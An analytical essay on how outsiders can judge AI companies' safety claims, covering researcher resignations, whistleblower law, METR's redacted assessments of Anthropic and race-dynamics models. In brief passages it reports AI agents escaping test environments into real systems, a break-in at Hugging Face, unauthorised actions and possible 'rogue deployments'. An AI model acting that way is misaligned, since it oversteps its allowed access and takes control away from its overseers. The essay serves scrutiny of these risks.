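Observers can distinguish quality control from suppression only by comparing how reviewers treat welcome and unwelcome results of similar quality. Suppose a company's researchers complete 40 equally sound studies, half of them favourable to its products. If reviewers approve 16 of the favourable studies and 8 of the others, the public sees 24 papers, two-thirds of them favourable. Each paper is accurate, but nobody outside the company can tell from reading them that the evidence was evenly divided.

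Researchers who notice the pattern may start avoiding studies that could produce unfavourable results. If they complete only 10 unfavourable studies and reviewers approve 4, the favourable share of published papers rises to 80%. Reviewers also block only 6 unfavourable papers instead of 12, so the company appears more open even though its published research has become more one-sided.

If researchers had to register studies before they knew the results, as medical researchers already do with clinical trials, the register would reveal some of the cases in which a firm holds back findings. The confidential test records that Ding proposes would do much the same. An outside auditor would also need to see the reviewers' reasons for each rejection. The register would still miss studies that researchers were afraid to propose.

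## Insiders who left over safety

A researcher who was afraid to propose a study may feel able to talk about the problem after resigning. A former employee can describe how managers agreed on the position in a company's statement, including which requests they turned down, how many people they assigned to a problem, and how staff talked about the danger among themselves. Tom Cunningham did this for OpenAI's economic research in his parting message.

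Resigning is also expensive, which can make it more convincing than an ordinary complaint. AI companies pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar rights), which employees own only once it "vests" after a set time at the company. Suppose Aldwick's tester resigns over the deleted backups. She loses $500,000 in unvested shares and half of her $300,000 annual salary during six months of looking for work. Few people would give up that $650,000 just for attention. If a competitor hires her the next day and replaces the shares, she loses nothing, and outsiders learn less from her resignation.

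### OpenAI's departures in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it then had, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team.

Explaining his departure publicly, Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew about the disagreements and the shortage at first hand. His claim that products were the reason was an interpretation, though he was well placed to judge. Nearly two years later, according to Tech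 Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest machines. That supports his account of the shortage but doesn't establish the reason for it, since managers may simply have thought the team's research unpromising.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Others could check some of what he reported. He told *Fortune* (2024) that resignations had cut the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI from about 30 to about 16. The magazine named eight who had left, in addition to Leike and Sutskever, but Kokotajlo could only infer why each had left. He also told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied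 this at first and confirmed it after the newspaper published the story.

Many former employees had a financial reason not to speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose equity that had already vested. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded that former employees who explained why they had resigned were probably giving up millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to the *New York Times*.

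A company that wants a former employee's silence usually has to pay for it, for example with a larger severance payment. OpenAI's terms instead put at risk what people had already earned, so the company paid nothing for their silence as long as the threat worked. The agreement also barred people who signed it from mentioning that it existed. Outsiders who heard nothing from a former employee could not tell whether that person was content or barred from speaking, much as buyers in Dye's model cannot tell whether a firm has no evidence or is hiding it.

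Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. *Vox* then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the agreement and promised not to cancel vested equity. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, expecting to lose his equity, but he kept it.

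On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

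The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed and which secrets were safe to publish. The signatories asked for it because ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years as a researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the danger, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there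 first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, but had heard how his colleagues talked about the risk and seen that AI models often recognise when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact" of the work. He acknowledged in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". For Anthropic, the claim that beating rivals comes before safety was therefore a prediction based on the company's incentives.

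Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making sure it does what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also mentioned, as something outsiders could verify, that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies' systems.

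*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts Joe Benton as a third Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, but Benton had left the company in late August and was about to join METR, the independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

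These statements are good evidence of what Anthropic's safety staff believe. Marks and Benton shared Coxon's view that competition drives the companies on, but none of the three identified a test that Anthropic had skipped or a result it had hidden because of a rival.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News carried. The company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". By 15 September the chief executives of frontier companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In asking that rivals be allowed to coordinate, Dario Amodei accepted Coxon's point about the race but did not explain what Anthropic would do if the race continued.

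### David Robinson and OpenAI's launches

Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay in the *Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he argued that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care (Reuters, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). OpenAI releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted precautions more like those in aviation and nuclear power.

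Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know how much time OpenAI's staff had to prepare for a launch. He inferred his forecast of larger failures from the method, and his comparison with nuclear power depends on how dangerous he thinks AI is. He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than any particular competitor, so his account is better evidence that the company rushed than of why it did.

OpenAI told Reuters that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training if necessary. According to Nolan, by early September it had taken steps to pause training while it investigated incidents in which its models had acted without authorisation. This supports OpenAI's reply but also fits Robinson's description, because the company acted after something had gone wrong.

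### How much a departure proves

An article in Lawfare argues that the 2024 resignations from OpenAI were themselves a reason for alarm. If Leike and Kokotajlo sincerely thought AI was a deadly serious matter, they would have left perhaps the best place to work on it only if OpenAI had really abandoned safety research. The article also considers innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI had found it would never build anything dangerous enough to need a safety team. But Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned and continued his work there, so his move shows only that he preferred Anthropic to OpenAI.

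Outsiders also hear much more about people who leave than about people who stay. Suppose a company has 30 safety researchers, and each has a 10% chance of resigning in protest during the year if the company is careless and a 2% chance if it is careful. At least one will resign 96% of the time at a careless company and 45% of the time at a careful one. If an outsider initially thinks the company is equally likely to be careless or careful, and learns only that someone resigned, the outsider should put the chance of carelessness at 68%. If the outsider knows that exactly one of the 30 resigned, the chance is 30%.

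By this reasoning, Kokotajlo's count of departures was more informative than any single farewell post. Losing 14 people out of 30 would be very unlikely at a careful company, even if some of them left for better jobs. The calculation overstates the evidence, though, because one resignation can prompt several more.

It also assumes that people who object will leave. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that outsiders still competed for jobs there. But people also stay for their shares and their friends, or because they hope to help. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately, according to Nolan. An observer who assumed that everyone who stayed was satisfied would have overlooked these employees.

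The attention a resignation receives is a poor guide to its value. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Coxon's more than 100 million, although the two made similar complaints. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to timing, since opposition to data centres had spread across the United States by September 2026. He also describes availability cascades, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it, so a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

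Confidentiality makes even a sincere account hard to check, because a departing employee who objects to something secret must either be vague or break a contract. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team complaining of "pressures to set aside what matters most", a phrase that could refer to almost any decision. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). Readers could see the advertisements for themselves and judge her fear that OpenAI would follow Facebook's path.

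Current employees who disclose too much can lose their jobs. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called improper handling of sensitive information. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026), Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved to judge whether the dismissals were justified. But he did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

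People who leave may also have something to gain. John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI's safety lead, Lilian Weng, joined Thinking Machines, a new AI company (Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). Someone working for a competitor benefits if customers lose confidence in their old employer. Benton calls for independent assessments of AI companies, which METR conducts.

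Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. That would help, although the figures can be hard to interpret. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would vest, but he still owns equity in OpenAI. His warning could make that equity more valuable, as people who call such warnings marketing would expect, or less valuable if it scares investors or leads to strict rules.

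### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon asked other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the *International AI Safety Report*, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He told researchers that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

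Bengio was judging these companies from outside, and his first-hand evidence concerns his own past. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he suspects that others now do the same. The escapes by AI agents that he mentions are public knowledge. Leike's shortage of computing power lends some support to Bengio's claim that companies have given safety research a lower priority, but only for OpenAI and only up to 2024. Bengio also wants to hire people for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build safe AI, and tells his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

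He accepts that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. Benton describes another reason, which is that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will take their places if they stop.

Whether that fear justifies staying depends on how good the replacement would be. Suppose a researcher's work lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.10 percentage points and her replacement's would lower it by 0.06. Her departure raises the risk by 0.04 points, so leaving is right if speaking freely would reduce it by more than that. The first well-known person to leave might do this by prompting new rules, while the tenth might get little attention. If Bengio persuades so many people that nobody good is left to replace her, each departure raises the risk by the full 0.10 points unless the company slows down as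 a result.

Bengio would reject one of the assumptions. If her work mainly lets the company release a powerful model sooner, it may raise the total risk, and in that case the prospect of a skilled replacement would not be reassuring.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, which removes those who would have complained most effectively. But he also argued that managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person might leave. A company can safely ignore employees who would never resign, and Coxon thought many of his colleagues had reached that point. He told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that they had accepted the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible.

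Leaving can also intensify competition. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to set up what they presented as a more responsible company, and it became OpenAI's main rival. Researchers who move to a regulator or an evaluator such as METR don't strengthen a competitor. Hubinger and Marks also avoided doing so by speaking publicly while keeping their jobs, but few employees are senior enough to count on their employer's tolerance.

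### What the law protects

OpenAI's 2024 policy change let former staff criticise the company, but they still had to keep its secrets. Whistleblower laws override confidentiality agreements only in certain cases. Under US trade secret law, for example, an employee may give a secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The table compares the main protections written for AI, one of which is still a proposal.

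| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
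| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies or Congress |

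California's act does not require the danger to be illegal, which partly meets the demands of the signatories of the 2024 letter. Large developers must also let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a system escaping its developer's control. An agent that deletes one hospital's backups would probably not qualify. The act also does not cover talking to journalists or posting online, so it would not have protected Coxon or Robinson if they had published confidential details to support their claims.

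Aldwick's tester might fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees who reasonably suspect that their employer is breaking a law. She could report Aldwick if it had falsely told hospitals that the agent never deletes backups, but she might have nothing to report if it had merely kept quiet and no rule required it to disclose the problem.

The EU's rules also depend on a breach, but the AI Act gives companies more duties that they could breach. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report that a company had skipped the assessment even if nobody had been hurt. It would be harder to report a company that had done the assessment properly and accepted a risk the employee thought far too high. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or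 if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. But member states apply it through their own laws, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may get little protection from it.

In the United States, federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud. Anthropic's staff could use it if the company had concealed a known danger from investors, but not if it had described the danger fully and carried on. The proposed federal act would fill part of this gap by covering a company's failure to respond to a serious danger, even if no other law forbade it. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up the protection.

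A right to complain achieves little if nobody investigates, as David Lochridge found when he reported OceanGate. An official who received a report about a frontier AI model would need the expertise to understand the report and the power to see the model's test results.

Even the proposed act might not cover Coxon's main concern. He expected that a company under enough pressure from its rivals would eventually ignore a specific danger, but he had not seen Anthropic do so. None of these laws gives an employee anywhere to report such an expectation.

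## What AI companies' safety reports and promises leave out

Coxon expected that competition would eventually lead Anthropic to ignore a danger. To judge whether he was right, outsiders rely largely on AI companies' own accounts of how they tested their models and their promises about what they will do with the results.

### Scoring what developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models underlying many AI products. It used 100 indicators, each describing one thing a company could disclose, such as the sources of its training data or how much computing power it used. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it has published enough information. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on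 the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 scores are not fully comparable with those from 2024 because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added new companies. But scores also fell by an average of 15.5 points among six companies that were not new: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had given before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

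Companies usually publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but they leave out details that others would need to judge those tests. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said little about their methods, gave too little information for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only sometimes let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen a published set of safety questions in training may do well on them and look safer than it is.

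Missing detail matters more for risks than for abilities. Customers can try a new model on their own work and soon notice if the company has exaggerated how well it writes code, but they can't check in the same way whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that such large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This is an interpretation, since the researchers scored what companies published and did not study the companies' reasons. They also write that the wide spread of scores mostly reflects how much each company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures.

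The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They may have scored well because business customers insist on documentation, or because they are not competing to build the most capable model and so have fewer secrets worth protecting. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but does compete to build the most capable model, and it scored in the middle. That favours the second explanation, though one company is not much evidence.

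### Late and missing system cards

AI companies sometimes release models before publishing their safety reports. Google described its March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who later supported parts of Coxon's account, called xAI's omission reckless. Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published a card.

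Publishing test results takes little time once the tests are finished. If a company's safety report appears weeks after the launch, either staff were still testing at launch or the company didn't require the report before launching. Either explanation suggests that the company was in a hurry, though not necessarily because of a competitor.

A model that never goes on sale may have no system card. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an internal model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Outsiders learned about Model 2 because Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover unreleased models.

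*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a test of whether Anthropic's models could find the causes of problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Claude Mythos 5, the company's best model on the market, scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. The report described the situation on 15 July, so its information was a month old when readers saw it.

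### What METR saw at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study how quickly its research was advancing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

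METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. It is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

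METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's AI development, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also found no bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data, holding Anthropic back. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check that finding.

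Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of its forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. It also warned that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

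Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI was also about the share of computing power given to safety work.

### How much companies let evaluators publish

Anthropic has allowed METR to publish more on other subjects. In October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of what the company had written about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

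Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, for a pilot study. METR judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where it noted otherwise (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

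| METR's work in 2026 | What companies could do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February–March | Redact non-public facts, or withdraw without anyone being told | Redacted nothing important, except where METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Redact or veto the review | Asked for minor changes |
| Assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, November | Redact non-public facts | Redacted most of the best evidence |

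The difference fits the idea of proprietary cost. A competitor could gain a great deal by learning how Anthropic had doubled its pace, but gains little by learning that Anthropic's agents might misbehave, since its own agents might do the same. However, METR also had far more internal data in the November assessment, so Anthropic had more to redact.

The pilot study's clean record is also less reassuring than it looks, because any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. Readers cannot tell whether a company besides the four named took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant. It needs good relations with the companies, and it acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither fully defensible nor central to the assessment. It also avoided inviting safety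 comparisons between companies, although customers choosing between them might have wanted such comparisons.

A company can also leave evidence out of its report without a redaction to show that something is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but thought the published evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report had no specific redactions to comment on but relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

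### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI doing the research, as a possible early warning of much faster acceleration. The company has said which precautions it plans to complete by then, including logs of all critical AI development, searches of those logs for signs of trouble, and ambitious projects to protect its systems against the most powerful attackers. Anthropic therefore has to do more once it accepts that this doubling has happened. It revised the definition of the threshold shortly before the August report, which lists the change in its introduction (Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)).

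Anthropic said in the public version of that report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

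The public sentence matches the central estimate but leaves out the uncertainty. Suppose Anthropic's best guess, after allowing for its suspicion that the estimate was too high, was 1.8, and that its uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that it had already passed two would then be about 25%. Readers of the public version would think it had not, because the doubt appears only in the private version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

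Using figures from the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but its main disagreement was that it thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

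Even the November estimate does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, which is below the threshold of two. But AI was already helping somewhat during METR's comparison period, so the acceleration since before AI helped at all would be larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

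It is unclear why Anthropic chose the firmer wording for the public. METR compared the two texts but did not report what their writers intended. Admitting that it might have doubled its pace could have encouraged competitors to speed up, alarmed regulators or triggered the precautions Anthropic had promised, but investors might have welcomed the news. The public report still disclosed signs of acceleration and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low".

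Anthropic also had a Claude model review part of the report and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have printed a less specific account. The public record was "poorer for its absence", according to the review, which is quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair, but readers still do not know what happened in the incident.

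### Whether secrecy protects the public

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, defended the November redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster (Brinsa).

The safety part of this argument is reasonable. If a faster race is more dangerous, a guide to speeding up research is dangerous too. If the missing evidence helped a competitor go from 1.4 times the old pace to Anthropic's 1.9, that competitor would achieve in a year what would otherwise take it about 16 months. The redactions are also consistent with Dario Amodei's request in September that the whole industry slow down.

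But a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions, because the details that would speed up a competitor are also the ones worth most to Anthropic. McCandlish mentioned both motives, and the reason Anthropic gave does not show which mattered more.

Anthropic's other actions are more informative. It shared the evidence in confidence with METR, an evaluator that could judge it, and let METR publish the embarrassing conclusion that the August report had understated the acceleration. A company that wanted only to protect its image would have done neither. The abandoned check on computing power counts against Anthropic, because competitors would have learned very little about how to speed up from a rough percentage of computing power used for safety work. The figure would mainly have helped the public judge whether Anthropic puts safety first.

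Secrecy can also make a race more dangerous by keeping governments ignorant. Competitors can already learn from METR's headline that doubling the pace is possible, which may be enough to make them try. To decide whether to intervene, officials need to know how strong the evidence is and what might slow the acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of that information.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Officials could then read the full evidence without publishing it, though they would have to keep it from leaking. A subpoena would also relieve METR of a conflict of interest, since METR depends on companies' goodwill for access and has acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

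### Promises that depend on competitors

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had published them by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting a model's release, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Amazon and xAI, for example, had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development, so they could have kept building and using a dangerous model internally without breaking those conditions.

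Some promises to stop also depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to state that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

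In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions for delaying a model that might be catastrophically dangerous. It now promises to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

The promises differ mainly in what would release each company from them. A competitor's product launch would release OpenAI, and everyone can see a launch, although OpenAI decides whether the competitor's safeguards are comparable. Anthropic's release depends on its own belief about its lead. Outsiders cannot check that belief without knowing how capable Anthropic's unreleased models are and how quickly it is improving them, which is the kind of evidence the company redacted in November.

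Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model applies only while it has a significant lead, so the promise is weakest when competition is most intense. Suppose two developers have both made this promise and are a month apart. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to delay. If one were a year ahead, it would have to delay, but it would also have less to lose by waiting.

If several companies adopted OpenAI's condition, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards, and each could cite the others as justification. OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk is meant to prevent this. But once a dangerous system is on the market, a company can more easily argue that a second one adds little risk.

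Both companies can reply that an unconditional promise might do more harm than good, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer stops and its customers move to a careless one. A company that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure is also more honest if it states the condition in advance. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the companies have themselves to blame for the race, because they spent years resisting laws that would have made their voluntary promises mandatory for everyone.

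### When competition speeds up a release

Competition does not always make companies launch early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI product now or test it for another period. In the model, releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and a company can then withdraw an unsafe one.

Suppose the product has an 80% chance of being safe, and the two companies use such similar technology that either both products are safe or neither is. Launching in the first period earns a company 4 from early customers if the product is safe and costs it 20 in liability if it is not, an average loss of 0.8. In the second period, the market for a safe product is worth 10. Companies that launched at the same time share it equally, but one that launched alone in the first period keeps 9. A company that waits can run a test that shows for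 certain whether the product is safe. The table shows what a company earns on average over both periods.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Company launches now | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Company waits | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore launch and earn 3.2 each, although each would have earned 4.0 if both had waited. In one case in five, they also cause an accident that the test would have prevented. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows and as the companies' technologies become more alike. Similarity matters because beating a competitor to market is worth more if the competitor would otherwise have had a safe product to sell.

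The companies may also race only because each expects the other to. In a variant of the example, a company launching alone keeps only 5.5 and the latecomer, which has to cut its prices, gets 2. Launching alone now earns a company 3.6, less than it earns when both wait, so it prefers to wait if its competitor waits. But if the competitor launches, waiting earns it 1.6 and launching earns it 3.2, so it prefers to launch. Either both wait or both launch, depending on what they expect of each other. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of race as driven by fear of missing out.

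### When competition delays a release

A company may prefer to let its competitor take the risk of launching first. Suppose launching first brings no extra customers, liability for an unsafe product is 26, and the test gives the right answer only 80% of the time. If both companies wait and rely on the test, each earns about 2.2. If one launches now instead, it earns 2.0, while its competitor watches what happens and earns 4.0.

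Each company therefore waits for the other to release early, even though together they would earn 6.0 if one did and only 4.3 if neither did. In this situation, competition leads to fewer early releases than would be best for the two companies combined.

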